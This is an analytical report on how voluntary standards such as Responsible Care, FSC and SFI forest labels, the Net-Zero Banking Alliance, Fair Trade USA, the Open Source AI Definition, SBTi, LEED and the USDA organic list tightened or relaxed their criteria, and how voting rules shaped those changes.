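An industry can also let its members report on themselves instead of using certifiers. The American chemical industry tried this after a 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

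The programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices, specified what activities companies had to carry out but not what results they had to achieve. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much, and might satisfy the rule by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside the company verified it, whereas the nuclear power industry had its own system of inspections. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time King and Lenox were writing, the association had not expelled any member for failing to meet the requirements.

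There were reasonable arguments that this might work anyway. Executives dislike being embarrassed in front of their peers, and laggards would have to face theirs at the association's many meetings. A code can also change what managers regard as normal, and companies can learn cheaper ways to cut pollution from one another. But economists predicted that poor performers would join to look like everybody else and then do very little.

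King and Lenox compared members of the programme with other chemical companies to see which prediction held. They concluded that opportunism can overcome even strong informal pressure, and that effective self-regulation is difficult for an industry without explicit sanctions. Lenox (2004) drew on this work in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, which lists the entry of poor performers, shirking by members and free riding as the main obstacles to self-regulation.

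The comparison can't isolate the effect of the lack of sanctions, because Responsible Care also let companies set their own targets and assess their own performance without outside checks. Membership was also voluntary, so members may have differed from other companies for reasons unrelated to the programme.

The industry later changed the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the criticism by saying a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and members now had to follow a security programme with third-party verification. The trade journalist Basta also describes mandatory compliance and auditing. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in the reform.

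This partly supports the optimistic view that a weak promise can become firmer once critics have something specific to attack. But the change took more than a decade, and adding an auditor does not by itself show that the plants became cleaner.

### The written criteria of two forest labels

All of this evidence concerns checks on compliance. A standard's owner can also respond to competition by weakening the standard itself, and forestry is a good place to look for that. In the United States, the FSC, founded by environmental activists and their allies, competes with the industry's own Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI).

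Scholars had disagreed for years about whether this rivalry was pulling forest standards up or down. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, argue that much of the disagreement arose because people meant different things by a strict standard. They distinguish three measures:

- Scope is the range of issues that the standard addresses.
- Prescriptiveness is how much freedom a requirement leaves to the company. A rule that the company may set aside is flexible. A compulsory rule to draw up a plan or procedure is somewhat prescriptive, and a compulsory rule about what happens in the forest itself is the most prescriptive.
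- The performance level is how much the rule demands, such as the largest area that a company may clear at once.

Suppose a standard has no rule on logging beside streams. If its owner adds a requirement for a written stream protection plan, the scope grows. If the owner then replaces the plan with a ban on felling within 10 metres of the water, the standard becomes more prescriptive. Widening the no-felling strip to 30 metres raises the performance level. Someone who looked only at scope would miss the last two changes.

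The two American labels had a similar scope, but the SFI often used language like the FSC's without imposing the same obligations. For example, the SFI asked companies for a written policy acknowledging a commitment to respect the rights of indigenous peoples, while the FSC required companies to obtain their free, prior and informed consent, on private as well as public land. The FSC also banned converting forest to other uses, with narrow exceptions, but the SFI had no specific policy on conversion.

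Judge-Lord and colleagues followed 48 issues from 2008 to 2016, using a list from a report for the green building sector. In most years neither label changed anything. The main revisions came in 2010, and these are the changes in prescriptiveness in that year:

| What happened on an issue | Number of issues |
|---|---|
| One label tightened more than the other, and the gap widened | 18 |
| Both tightened by a similar amount | 3 |
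| A label tightened, and the gap narrowed | 1 |
| One tightened while the other loosened, and the gap widened | 3 |
| A label loosened, and the gap narrowed | 2 |
| Both loosened by a similar amount | 0 |
| Neither changed | 21 |

The FSC and the SFI did not loosen their standards together on any issue. The FSC, the stricter label, loosened towards the SFI on two issues by removing requirements about benefits to local communities and about land tenure, and its critics could fairly ask why. A simple race to the bottom would produce at least one of these patterns, but on 22 issues there was tightening without any loosening.

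On most of the 18 issues where the gap widened, the FSC tightened its rules and the SFI left its own unchanged. Usually the label that was already stricter on an issue became stricter still. This wasn't a race to the top either, because the SFI would then have followed the FSC upwards to protect its credibility. The result is closer to the simulations by Fischer and Lyon in which an NGO responds to an industry label by concentrating on its most committed firms.

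The kind of requirement also differed. The FSC's additions mostly concerned ecology, including clear-cutting, species at risk and soil protection, and were more likely to cost companies money. The SFI tended to be stricter on things companies might want anyway, such as training workers, educating the public and making full use of felled trees. A simple count of new rules would show both labels tightening but not the difference in cost to companies. But in 2015 the SFI also added rules on chemicals, plantations and tribal land, which probably had a net cost for the industry.

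Judge-Lord and colleagues also compared the FSC's global principles with those of PEFC, a programme that endorses other forest standards, and found a slightly different pattern from the one in the United States. PEFC tightened its principles slightly faster and came to cover similar issues, though the FSC's remained more prescriptive, especially on ecology.

This method has limits that its authors partly acknowledge. It covers written requirements but not auditing or enforcement. Performance levels are mostly too different to add together, so the table reports only prescriptiveness. The method also weights each issue equally, although a new rule on clear-cutting may affect a forest far more than one on public education.

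The comparison also cannot show what competition caused. The FSC had a rival throughout the study period, so it is impossible to say whether it would have tightened its criteria more or less without one. Its voting chambers, which give different interests separate votes, may explain why its criteria held up. The study also begins in 2008, when the two labels had already been competing for years, so the coding would miss any earlier drafts that the rivalry had weakened or proposals it had discouraged.

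Tightening a standard's text can drive companies away. In another part of her thesis, Isman and her co-authors studied a 2014 change to FSC's rules that required companies to preserve at least 80% of the intact forest landscapes (large areas of forest still in their natural state) within certified forests. In Russia, logging concessions that contained intact forest then became less likely to obtain or keep an FSC certificate than concessions that had none.

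The researchers compared the change over time in both groups, which makes it less likely that a general trend in Russian forestry explains the result. They found signs that the rule helped conservation in the forests that stayed certified, but no reduction in the loss of tree cover within the intact areas. The owner of a standard therefore has reason to fear losing members over a strict new rule, even if the rule does some good.

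### Stricter text with weaker checks

The research on written criteria is more encouraging than the research on auditors, but the two are compatible. Suppose a standard has ten requirements and auditors enforce eight of them. The owner adds two more, and companies respond by switching to more lenient auditors, who enforce only seven of the twelve. A comparison of the two editions would show that the standard became stricter, even though certified companies now have to meet seven requirements instead of eight.

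Auditing is likely to weaken before a standard's text does. Critics can point to a deleted rule, but leniency is spread across thousands of separate audits, and each lenient decision helps one client and looks like a judgement about local conditions. A company that can't persuade the standard's owner to drop a rule may still find a certifier who seldom enforces it. Stricter rules could even make a lenient certifier more attractive, because there would be more violations to overlook.

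The evidence on the FSC comes closest to covering both a standard's text and its audits. The FSC added many requirements to its American standard in 2010, and some years later its certifiers in the Americas and Asia differed roughly threefold in how many violations they reported. But Isman's figures compare certifiers with one another, so they do not show whether audits became more lenient after the text became stricter. The two studies also cover different years, and their countries only partly overlap.

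A convincing test would require researchers to code a voluntary standard before and after a revision, as Judge-Lord and colleagues did, and to send independent inspectors to a random sample of certified sites both times, as Duflo and colleagues did in Gujarat. They would also have to visit the companies that gave up the label in between, since a standard can look stricter simply because the worst performers have left.

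## Case histories of standards that relaxed their criteria to keep members or influence

The American forest labels mostly tightened their written criteria while they competed. Other standards have publicly moved toward looser criteria, and the people who ran them explained why. The four cases below concern bank lending, coffee, AI models and corporate climate targets. In each, the standard's owner loosened a criterion, set it lower than some supporters wanted, or tried to loosen it and met resistance.

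### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The United Nations convened the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in 2021. Its member banks promised to cut the emissions they finance, mainly those of the companies they lend to, to net zero by 2050. They also had to set 2030 targets consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C, starting with the most polluting sectors (ESG Today, *Net Zero Banking Alliance Drops Requirement to Align Financing with 1.5°C*). In March 2024 the members voted to also cover the shares and bonds they help clients issue, which UNEP FI (2024), the UN's finance initiative, described as the largest source of emissions for some banks. At its peak the alliance had nearly 150 members with more than 40% of the world's banking assets (Mexico Business News, *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down*, 2025).

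Then six of the largest American banks left between late December 2024 and early January 2025, after Donald Trump's re-election, and five leading Canadian banks followed within weeks. Some American lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law.

On 15 April 2025 the alliance announced that its remaining members had voted "overwhelmingly" for new guidelines. The banks were voting on rules that bound themselves. Anthropic was also changing its own rules when it later removed the pause commitment from its safety framework. The alliance's vote ended a year-long strategic review, so it had begun reconsidering its rules before the American banks left.

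The new wording, according to ESG Dive's comparison with the old, required banks to align their targets with warming of "well below" 2°C while "striving for 1.5°C". ABN AMRO's *NZBA loosens climate ambitions* lists three less prominent changes from the same vote. The new guidelines encouraged banks to set targets within 18 months of joining, where the old ones had required it. Banks no longer had to explain departures from the guidelines, and the rules on coal phase-out targets became looser.

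The alliance's chair told Reuters that the change reflected how slowly the real economy was moving (Furness, 2025, *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target*). This argument is reasonable, because a bank that lends to steelworks and airlines that are not on a 1.5°C path can get onto one only by dropping them, and they may then borrow from a bank that has no targets. The new wording also follows the Paris Agreement, and the alliance said it would now focus on financing the changes that clients needed to make.

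ABN AMRO's economists nevertheless called the new guidelines a rollback. Triodos, a Dutch ethical bank, left the alliance in protest on the day of the announcement, according to BusinessGreen's *Net Zero Banking Alliance votes 'overwhelmingly' to loosen requirements*. The slow economy is also a poor reason to end the duty to explain, because a bank with slow-moving clients could have given that as its explanation.

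The alliance closed despite loosening its rules. On 27 August its steering group asked members to vote on ending membership and leaving the guidance as a framework for banks to use. UNEP FI (2025) presented this model as the best way to continue supporting banks. The members agreed, and on 3 October the alliance ceased operations immediately, though its guidance stayed available (Insurance Journal, 2025). Later that month, TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025) found that 61% of the banks it assessed had no policy to encourage their high-emitting clients to change. That figure doesn't measure the alliance's effect, because it doesn't compare members with similar non-members.

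The new guidelines probably addressed the wrong problem. They made membership easier for banks that found 1.5°C too demanding, but the antitrust allegation was about belonging to the group at all, and a milder target hardly protects a bank from the charge of colluding with its competitors. Ending membership did address that objection, but by then the alliance had collapsed.

### Fair Trade USA and plantation coffee

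Fair trade labels promise producers better terms, including a premium to spend on shared projects. Fairtrade International, which ran the global system, certified coffee only from small farmers who belonged to democratically organised cooperatives. It also certified some products, such as tea, from large estates.

The pressure came not from a threat to leave but from Fair Trade USA, the system's American member, which wanted to double American sales for fair trade farmers by 2015. Supermarket News reported that fair trade sales grew fastest in mainstream supermarkets, at 17.1%. The label excluded every coffee estate, which limited how much those shops could buy.

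Fair Trade USA decided on its own to leave the international FLO network because the network's rule for coffee prevented it from certifying estates. The two organisations announced the separation on 15 September 2011 in a joint statement, which Fair Jewelry Action's *Fair Trade USA Leaves The International FLO Network* reproduced, and the separation took effect at the end of that year. An alliance of producer networks complained that nobody had consulted them. The split went beyond forum shopping because the labelling organisation itself left and wrote an easier standard.

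The new rules admitted coffee estates with hired workers, as well as small farmers who had no cooperative to join. They also opened cocoa and sugar to plantations, according to the fair trade company Equal Exchange (quoted in Green Earth Organics, 2012).

Fair Trade USA's stated reason was consistency. In its own account, carried in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Fair Trade USA*, it argued that the system treated coffee differently from tea and bananas and so shut out many people who needed help. This argument is strong, because a hired coffee picker may well be poorer than a farmer who owns land, and the old rule offered the picker nothing.

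The first certified coffee estate, an organic farm in Brazil, gave the argument some support. Its 110 workers elected a committee, which voted to spend the premium on medical exams, eye care, dental services and classes. FoodIngredientsFirst's *Fair Trade USA and Partners Drive Record Growth in Coffee Imports* also reports that the farm and the local union agreed on a 20% pay rise for field workers. But the rise depended on sales the farm expected from certification, and the first farm to join a scheme is unlikely to be typical.

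Critics thought that estates would take sales from the cooperatives that fair trade coffee was meant to help. Red Café, which represented Fairtrade producers, called the change "contrary to the founding principles of fair trade". Red Café's president agreed that workers' rights needed defending but thought this was a job for governments and the International Labour Organization, according to World Tea News' *Fair Trade USA Splits with FLO*. Other critics objected mainly to how Fair Trade USA had acted. A statement in Common Dreams (2011) accused it of making unilateral decisions that fell short of the movement's principles of transparency and accountability.

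Whether this was erosion depends partly on one's view of the standard's purpose. The Center for Global Development (2011) described the split as part of a long debate over whether fair trade is a market or a movement. Admitting estates extends the standard to people it had neglected if the purpose is to sell more goods on decent terms, but it removes the most important criterion if the purpose is to help small farmers compete with estates. The timing and the sales target suggest that growth was a major motive, though an organisation can want to grow because it believes its label does good.

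The split left American shoppers with two fair trade labels for coffee. Grist's *Fair trade lite* (2011) noted that buying ethical coffee had been relatively simple until then, and called the new standards less stringent. The theory predicts the most trouble in this situation, because the labels had similar names and few shoppers would know which one admitted plantations.

Fair Trade USA still faced criticism after leaving. Fair World Project's *Issues & Challenges in Fair Trade* (2012) claims that the group's campaign forced Fair Trade USA to revise a weak draft policy on products with several ingredients. Judging the decision on coffee would require several years of separate sales figures for estates and cooperatives, to show whether the estates' sales added to the cooperatives' sales or replaced them.

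### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the definition of open source software, which requires developers to make the source code available so that others can study and change the program. An AI model is harder to classify because it depends on training data as well as code, and its behaviour is stored in weights, the numbers that training produces. The dispute was about whether applying the source code rule to AI should mean requiring developers to release the training data too. OSI had no earlier AI standard to loosen.

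Many AI developers already called their models open source, including Meta with its Llama models. Without a definition from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), companies would decide for themselves what the term meant, but they might ignore a very strict one. OSI's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* argued that a stricter definition would leave open source AI with a "tiny" niche, even compared with the place of open source in ordinary software.

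The Open Source Initiative (OSI) developed the definition over two years, with volunteer working groups, public online meetings every two weeks and workshops on several continents. The release candidate needed support from at least two representatives of each of six stakeholder groups, and OSI raised this to at least five for the final version. OSI's board created a committee to approve the final text and set the rules for maintaining it.

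The treatment of data came out of this process. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, reviewers had ranked the training datasets below the training code in importance. Critics disputed the votes behind that ranking. Even an accurate count would not settle whether reviewers wanted the data released, because people can think that code matters more than data and still want developers to release both. Another weakness is that the endorsement rule counts supporters but not opponents, so a group in which five representatives endorsed the text and fifty rejected it would have met the threshold.

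The definition of open source AI that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published in October 2024 requires developers to describe their training data in enough detail that "a skilled person can recreate a substantially equivalent system" with the same or similar data, but it does not require them to release the data. OSI compares the required information to a recipe that lists every ingredient, where the cook bought it and how to prepare the dish.

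Besides fearing that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche, OSI reasoned that some data cannot be shared. A hospital that trained a model on patient records, for example, could publish the code, the weights and a full description of the records, but not the records themselves. Its model could never qualify under a rule that required releasing the training data. OSI also argued that its software definition makes full reproducibility possible without requiring it, and that other organisations remain free to demand more. Open Future, a group that promotes openness online, supported the result in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward*.

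Critics objected mainly that the definition does not require developers to release their training data. BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) called this a gap that would eventually need filling. An outsider who has only a description of the data cannot search the data for a particular book or private message, or retrain the model without some of it. A model trained on similar data may perform about as well but have different faults. The hospital example justifies an exception only for data that nobody may share, but the definition also lets a developer withhold data that it could lawfully publish.

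The niche argument is weaker than it looks because it concerns how many models would qualify rather than what someone needs to study one. Still, developers have little reason to try to meet a definition that almost nobody can.

OSI kept its text despite the criticism. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* (2024) found no material difference between the release candidate and the final version. According to The Decoder, Meta's Llama still failed the criteria, so the compromise did not admit the best-known company using the term. OSI gave up the strictest reading of openness, but it did not simply write a definition to suit the largest developers, and it remained in conflict with Meta.

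### The Science Based Targets initiative

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) checks whether companies' targets for cutting emissions are consistent with climate science. The hardest targets concern scope 3 emissions, which come from a company's suppliers and customers. For a carmaker, these include the emissions from making the steel it buys and from the petrol its cars burn. SBTi's standard did not allow companies to meet their targets with carbon credits, which are certificates that someone elsewhere has avoided or removed a tonne of emissions.

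Many companies were struggling to keep their promises about scope 3 emissions. A major funder, the Bezos Earth Fund, was also interested in the role of offsets. It had pledged $18 million to SBTi in 2021, and in one year it and the Ikea Foundation together provided 61% of SBTi's funding, according to Weston's *Jeff Bezos fund ends support for climate group*. National Observer (2024) reported that the fund held a two-day meeting in London in March 2024 with the role of offsets on the agenda. This doesn't show that the fund dictated SBTi's position on offsets.

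In a statement published on 9 April, SBTi's board of trustees said SBTi had "decided to extend" the use of environmental attribute certificates, a category that includes carbon credits, to scope 3 emissions (SBTi, 2024). SBTi would draft the limits and safeguards by July.

Most of the staff learned of the board's decision when the public did. In a letter published in full in Trellis' *Read the leaked protest letter from SBTi staff* (2024), they objected that the board had no authority to make it alone. A procedure that the board itself had approved four months earlier required an independent Technical Council to approve any change to a standard, but nobody had informed or consulted the council. The staff were also still analysing the evidence on certificates. Dozens of them called for the chief executive and board members to resign.

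Within three days SBTi's board clarified that no standard had changed and that any revision would go through research, drafting, public consultation and the council's approval. A week later SBTi called the original statement a "strategic steer" and regretted that it had been "open to misinterpretation", though the statement had used the word "decided", which is hard to read as only a steer.

#### The arguments over carbon credits

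The board reasoned that credits could speed up climate action while companies worked on eliminating emissions at the source. Mendiluce and Rambharos (2024), in *Why the SBTi's proposal to include carbon credits*, welcomed the proposal as a bold step. In June, a group of supporters asked for a more cautious version, with limited, near-term use and safeguards, in The Nature Conservancy's *Joint Open Letter on the Use of High-Quality Carbon Credits* (2024). A manufacturer that cannot yet buy enough clean steel could pay for cuts elsewhere now, but a standard that doesn't count those cuts may discourage it from paying for them.

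Critics answered that a credit lets a company report progress while its own supply chain emits as much as before. NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Board's statement on carbon credits is not grounded in science* (2024) added that the board had pre-empted the review of the evidence. SBTi published that review in July. According to ESG Today's *SBTi Appears to Backtrack on Use of Carbon Credits*, it highlighted studies that had found various types of credits ineffective and warned that offsetting could hinder the transition. The review gave the board little support, though it was not an unbiased survey of the credit market, because it drew on voluntarily submitted evidence that the staff had described as very uneven in quality.

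The chief executive resigned that summer, citing personal reasons. The Bezos Earth Fund later stopped funding SBTi. Weston reported this amid concerns that American billionaires were giving in to Trump, while ESG Post's *Bezos Earth Fund ends funding for Science Based Targets Initiative* reported that the three-year grant had ended on schedule and SBTi had not sought to renew it.

#### The standard that came out two years later

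SBTi then followed its procedure. It held two public consultations, which drew 857 and 915 survey responses, and tested the draft with companies. In both rounds, industry supplied three quarters of the responses and civil society supplied a tenth or less. The Technical Council reviewed the text criterion by criterion and approved it on 8 May 2026, and the board adopted it on 21 May, according to SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026).

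Hans and Mooldijk (2026), in *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, compared the new edition with the one before it. These are some of the provisions they list:

| Provision | Version 1.3.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Offsetting to meet targets | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Net-zero target | Required | Optional |
| Emissions a company may leave uncut and neutralise at net zero | At most 5–10% in most sectors | No maximum share |
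| Plan for reaching the targets | Not required | Required |
| Commitment to phase out revenue from unabated fossil fuels | Not required | Required where relevant |
| Support for removing carbon from the air | Not required | At least 1% of emissions from 2035 |

The standard did not loosen on the question that started the dispute. SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026) lets companies earn separate recognition for buying carbon credits, but only as "a complement and not a substitute" for cutting their own emissions. The board did get part of what it had announced. A company that cannot cut certain emissions directly may now, under conditions, buy certificates for low-carbon goods of the same kind, such as steel, and count them towards its target. It has to report them separately from its physical emissions.

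Elsewhere, the new edition tightens some rules and loosens others, though SBTi says that not all of the looser rules are new. It says net-zero targets are optional because this edition also replaces an older set of near-term criteria, which never required companies to have a net-zero target.

The rule on carbon removal is the clearest sign of pressure from adopters. According to SBTi's *Basis for Conclusions Report* (2026), 60% of respondents to the first consultation thought compulsory removals would be a barrier to entry. The second draft postponed the requirement until 2030. When SBTi asked companies about that date, 45% said it would deter them from seeking approval or make them less interested or less ready to seek it. SBTi moved the date to 2035, citing the risk of deterring companies as one reason.

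Even so, the final rule is stricter than the previous edition, which only recommended such action. Comparing the two editions, as Judge-Lord and colleagues did for the forest labels, would show that the rule became stricter but not that companies gained five years between drafts.

Another draft would have required large electricity users to match their consumption, hour by hour, with low-carbon power. The final text requires them only to report how much they match and offers recognition to those that do well. In this case, SBTi may have relaxed the requirement because of real uncertainty. Its *Technical Council Meeting Minutes* (2026) record scientific arguments on both sides, and SBTi has promised to collect more evidence.

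SBTi's chair, Francesco Starace, defends the new approach in his foreword to the standard, writing that companies set targets in good faith but depended on thousands of suppliers and on technologies that were not yet available at scale. The new edition therefore requires best efforts. A company that misses a target can stay in the scheme if it used the means it had and reported the obstacles, but it must make steeper cuts in the next five years. Smaller companies, and medium-sized ones in poorer countries, have fewer duties, which should let more of them take part. Larger companies must have outsiders check their data. The new edition also adds an assessment at the end of each five-year cycle, whereas the previous one had no standard way of checking whether companies met their targets.

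Hans and Mooldijk welcome several of these additions but worry about the number of options, because two companies in the same industry could receive the same approval for targets that outsiders cannot compare. They point out that under the old edition, the ultra-fast fashion company Shein had already obtained the same 1.5°C approval as H&M, despite large differences in the integrity of their climate strategies. They fear that SBTi will mobilise many companies instead of identifying the leaders.

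Companies can also choose between editions until 31 January 2028, when the old one closes to new targets. This is a mild form of forum shopping under a single label. SBTi says in its questions and answers, *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2026), that "flexibilities under Version 1 may be attractive".

### Did relaxing the criteria preserve influence?

Relaxing its rules did not save the banking alliance, though it might have collapsed sooner with the old ones. Fair Trade USA gained producers that the international system would have refused, but it lost the support of much of the movement that had given the label its meaning. OSI kept its place in the debate over what open source AI means, but it did not persuade Meta to meet its terms. SBTi is the most useful comparison because it kept the disputed criterion, a ban on offsetting. Starace reports that record numbers of companies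 submitted targets in 2024 and 2025, while the ban was still in force. More than 11,000 companies now have approved targets.

SBTi's growth is evidence against the claim that it had to accept carbon credits to remain relevant. It does not prove that strictness attracts companies, because some had probably been preparing their targets for years and others may have expected the rules to loosen.

Relaxing a criterion seems most likely to work when that criterion is what keeps adopters away. The old rule barred coffee estates from joining. Criteria were much less of an obstacle for the American banks, which faced political and legal pressure over membership itself. If a standard's owner loosens its rules without finding out why members are leaving, it may win nobody back and also lose its strictest supporters, as the alliance lost Triodos.

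The answer also depends on what kind of influence the owner wants. A standard can gain adopters while its approval becomes less informative to outsiders, which is what Hans and Mooldijk fear for SBTi. Fair Trade USA could reach more workers, but shoppers could no longer tell from its label whether their coffee came from a small farmer. An owner may notice the new adopters well before the loss of information, because adopters are easy to count.

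These four cases were included because someone changed a criterion or tried to, so they cannot show how often relaxing a standard works. Suppose 100 standards come under pressure, 20 relax their criteria, and 10 of those 20 lose their influence anyway. If 60 of the 80 that hold firm also lose their influence, relaxing is the better choice. If only 8 of them do, relaxing is much worse. A fair comparison needs the owners that held firm, including those whose standards nobody remembers. It also needs decisions like those on the LEED label for green buildings, organic food and web standards, where the voting rules helped determine whether a proposal to relax the criteria could pass.

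## How voting rules protected or failed to protect criteria

Builders who want a LEED rating for an office block collect points for measures such as saving energy and water or choosing greener materials. The US Green Building Council (USGBC) owns the standard. From its first version in 2000, LEED offered one point for certified wood, but only for wood with the FSC label. Other forest labels, above all the SFI, wanted the same recognition. In late 2010, USGBC's members voted on a plan that could have made other labels eligible. The plan failed even though most of those who voted supported it.

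### A majority that fell short

In 2006 USGBC's board had asked a group of volunteer experts to study the wood credit. The group proposed that LEED stop naming the FSC and judge every forest label against a common benchmark. Their third draft allowed partial credit, and Malin (2010), in *Revised LEED Wood Credit Slammed from Both Sides*, expected it to give FSC wood full credit and SFI wood half. Architectural Record (2010) expected much the same result from the fourth draft, which went to a vote.

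USGBC normally ballots its entire membership, but for this vote it created a special voting body so that producers, users and general interest groups, such as public agencies and environmental organisations, would all have a say. According to Builder's *Proposed Wood-Certification Benchmarks for LEED Fail to Win Enough Support*, 965 people from 774 member companies signed up, and 54% of them voted. Of those, 55% voted for the change, short of the two thirds it needed, while 42% voted against and 3% abstained.

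That makes about 521 votes, with roughly 287 in favour and 219 against. Two thirds of 521 is 348, so the proposal fell about 61 votes short. If abstentions don't count, it needed about 337 and missed by 50. It would have passed comfortably under a simple majority rule.

But many of the 219 were not voting for a stricter standard. The FSC's American office campaigned for a no vote under the slogan "FSC or better", while the SFI promised to vote no because it found the benchmark too complex and thought USGBC had ignored stakeholders. The published totals don't separate the two camps. A two-thirds rule protects whatever criterion is already in force, which here happened to be the strict one. If LEED had originally accepted every label, the same rule would have made it just as hard to restrict the point to FSC-certified wood.

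According to GreenBiz's *USGBC Wood Policy Stands (for Now) After Battle Over Eco-Labels*, the FSC's American president wanted a quick second ballot on a tougher benchmark and was confident it would pass. USGBC said only that wood would be one of many topics in the next revision of LEED.

### The pilot credit of 2016

USGBC had been under outside pressure for years. The fullest account comes from the Sierra Club, an environmental group, and reflects its support for the FSC. *Connecting the Dots* (2011) reports that the SFI's supporters recruited 14 state governors and 79 members of Congress to press USGBC before the vote, while 12 environmental groups wrote to USGBC members to argue the other side.

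In 2004 the American Forest and Paper Association also joined plastics and vinyl trade groups in funding the launch of an organisation that promotes Green Globes, a rival rating system that gives all the main forest labels equal recognition. Sierra Club's *Does the US Green Building Council Consider This Responsible Forest Management* reports that by 2016 governors or legislatures in half a dozen states had banned the use of LEED, and politicians had tried to do so in many more. A ban puts more pressure on a standard's owner than ordinary competition does, because it also takes away adopters who were happy with the standard.

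In April 2016 USGBC opened LEED to the other labels without a member ballot. It used a pilot credit, an optional alternative way to earn existing points, which FMLink's *USGBC* (2016) lists among that quarter's addenda to the rating system. Green Building Law Update's *What the LEED Pilot for Wood Is and What It Is Not* (2016) quotes the condition that at least half of a project's wood products, by cost, had to come from certified sources as defined in a technical standard from ASTM. The Sierra Club objected that this definition treats all forest certification systems as equivalent. An SFI vice-president agreed that the pilot made his label eligible for LEED credit, but he welcomed the change.

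USGBC's stated purpose was to keep illegally logged wood out of buildings. Melton (2016) points out in *LEED Pilots Legal Wood, Expansion of Certified Wood* that LEED had no requirement to check where uncertified timber came from. The pilot was supposed to test a rule that might later become compulsory for every project, and such a rule could do more for forests than a single optional point. Even the Sierra Club said that everyone could support it.

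However, USGBC could have tested a legality check without also letting SFI wood count towards the certified wood credit. Combining the two makes the pilot look like a way around the 2010 ballot. The Sierra Club suspected that the industry had helped to write the pilot, because the SFI and two allied organisations published statements within 24 hours. Their speed suggests that they knew about the pilot in advance, but it doesn't show who drafted it. LEED's members may also have changed their minds in six years, and a second ballot would have shown whether they had.

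The two-thirds rule evidently covered changes to a credit but not the addition of another way to earn it. Under ISEAL's test, the pilot would have counted as a substantive change, because it let builders using SFI wood earn a point they could not earn before.

### Reversing the default in organic food

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) sets the American organic standard. The standard is voluntary because no farm has to sell organic food, but the law restricts use of the word "organic." It bans synthetic substances unless they appear on a National List of exemptions. A 15-member advisory board reviews each listing within five years, which the industry calls the sunset process.

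The law requires two thirds of the votes cast to pass any motion. Until 2013 the board voted on a motion to renew each substance, and a failed motion counted as a recommendation to remove it. In September 2013 USDA's *National Organic Program-Sunset Process* (2013) announced that the board would vote only on motions to remove a substance. If such a motion fails, the substance stays.

With all 15 members voting, two thirds is 10 votes. Before the change, an exemption therefore needed 10 supporters to survive, and 6 opponents could end it by leaving only 9 in favour. Since the change, ending it has taken 10 opponents. The threshold is the same, but the default has reversed:

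| Members who want the exemption to end | Outcome before the change | Outcome after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Stays | Stays |
| 6 to 9 | Ends | Stays |
| 10 to 15 | Ends | Ends |

The reversal matters only when the board is fairly evenly divided, but that is also when people fight hardest over a substance. (In every case the board only makes a recommendation, and USDA decides whether to act on it.)

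The exemption for hops shows how the old default worked. It allowed brewers to use non-organic hops in organic beer, but in 2010 the board decided to let it lapse in 2013. Food Safety News' *Controversy erupts over synthetics in organic agriculture* (2014) reports that beer labelled organic has needed organic hops ever since. A brewer who knows that an exemption may end has a reason to find an organic supplier. Center for Food Safety's *New USDA announcement undermines organic standards* argues that the new policy weakens this incentive. A former chairman of the board, quoted by the Cornucopia Institute, said that USDA had turned the process "on its head".

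USDA had some reasonable arguments. Farmers and food companies build their production around permitted substances, and under the old rule a minority of the board could remove one. In *Sunset Review Renewal Process*, USDA objects that two fifths of the votes were enough to do this, fewer than the law requires for a decisive vote. The new rule also matches the separate procedure that lets anyone petition to remove a substance, and it gives the public two chances to comment before the board decides instead of one.

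USDA's legal argument is weaker than it sounds. The law sets how many votes decide a motion, but the passage USDA relies on does not specify whether the motion should be to renew a substance or to remove it. Both rules let 6 members overrule 9, but the old rule let them remove a substance and the new one lets them keep it. Which rule is better depends on whether exemptions are supposed to be temporary, and a five-year sunset suggests that they are.

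The National List also contains natural substances that organic farmers may not use. The old default applied to those listings too, so 6 members could have recommended lifting a ban. For these substances, reversing the default made the standard harder to loosen.

USDA made two other changes that limit the board. A proposal to remove a substance must now come from a subcommittee and be made public before the second meeting, so the full board can't vote on removal unless the subcommittee proposes it. The board also can no longer use the review to restrict how farmers use a substance. Such restrictions had been a compromise between keeping a substance and banning it. Anyone who wants a tighter restriction must now file a petition.

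USDA changed the procedure without a board vote, in a notice published on 16 September 2013 that took effect the next day. Critics said USDA should have consulted the board first. The two-thirds rule applied only to decisions on individual substances, so it did not stop USDA from rewriting the procedure on its own.

It is hard to say whether the reversal counts as erosion. USDA wrote of giving the industry "regulatory certainty" and avoiding disruption, which shows concern for existing adopters, but there is no sign that they were threatening to leave. The reversal's effect on the standard would show up in the removal motions that won between 6 and 9 votes after 2013, and in those that subcommittees never proposed because they expected them to fail.

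### The FSC's three chambers and its cut-off date

The FSC divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers, each with a third of the total vote. It splits each chamber's share equally between members from the global North and the global South. Within each half, organisations hold 90% of the vote and individuals 10%. A timber company therefore cannot increase the economic chamber's third of the vote by persuading fifty others to join.

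According to FSC's summary of its statutes, a motion passes only if more than half of the voting power in every chamber is present, a simple majority of each chamber votes in favour, and two thirds of all votes together are in favour. Abstentions don't count in either majority.

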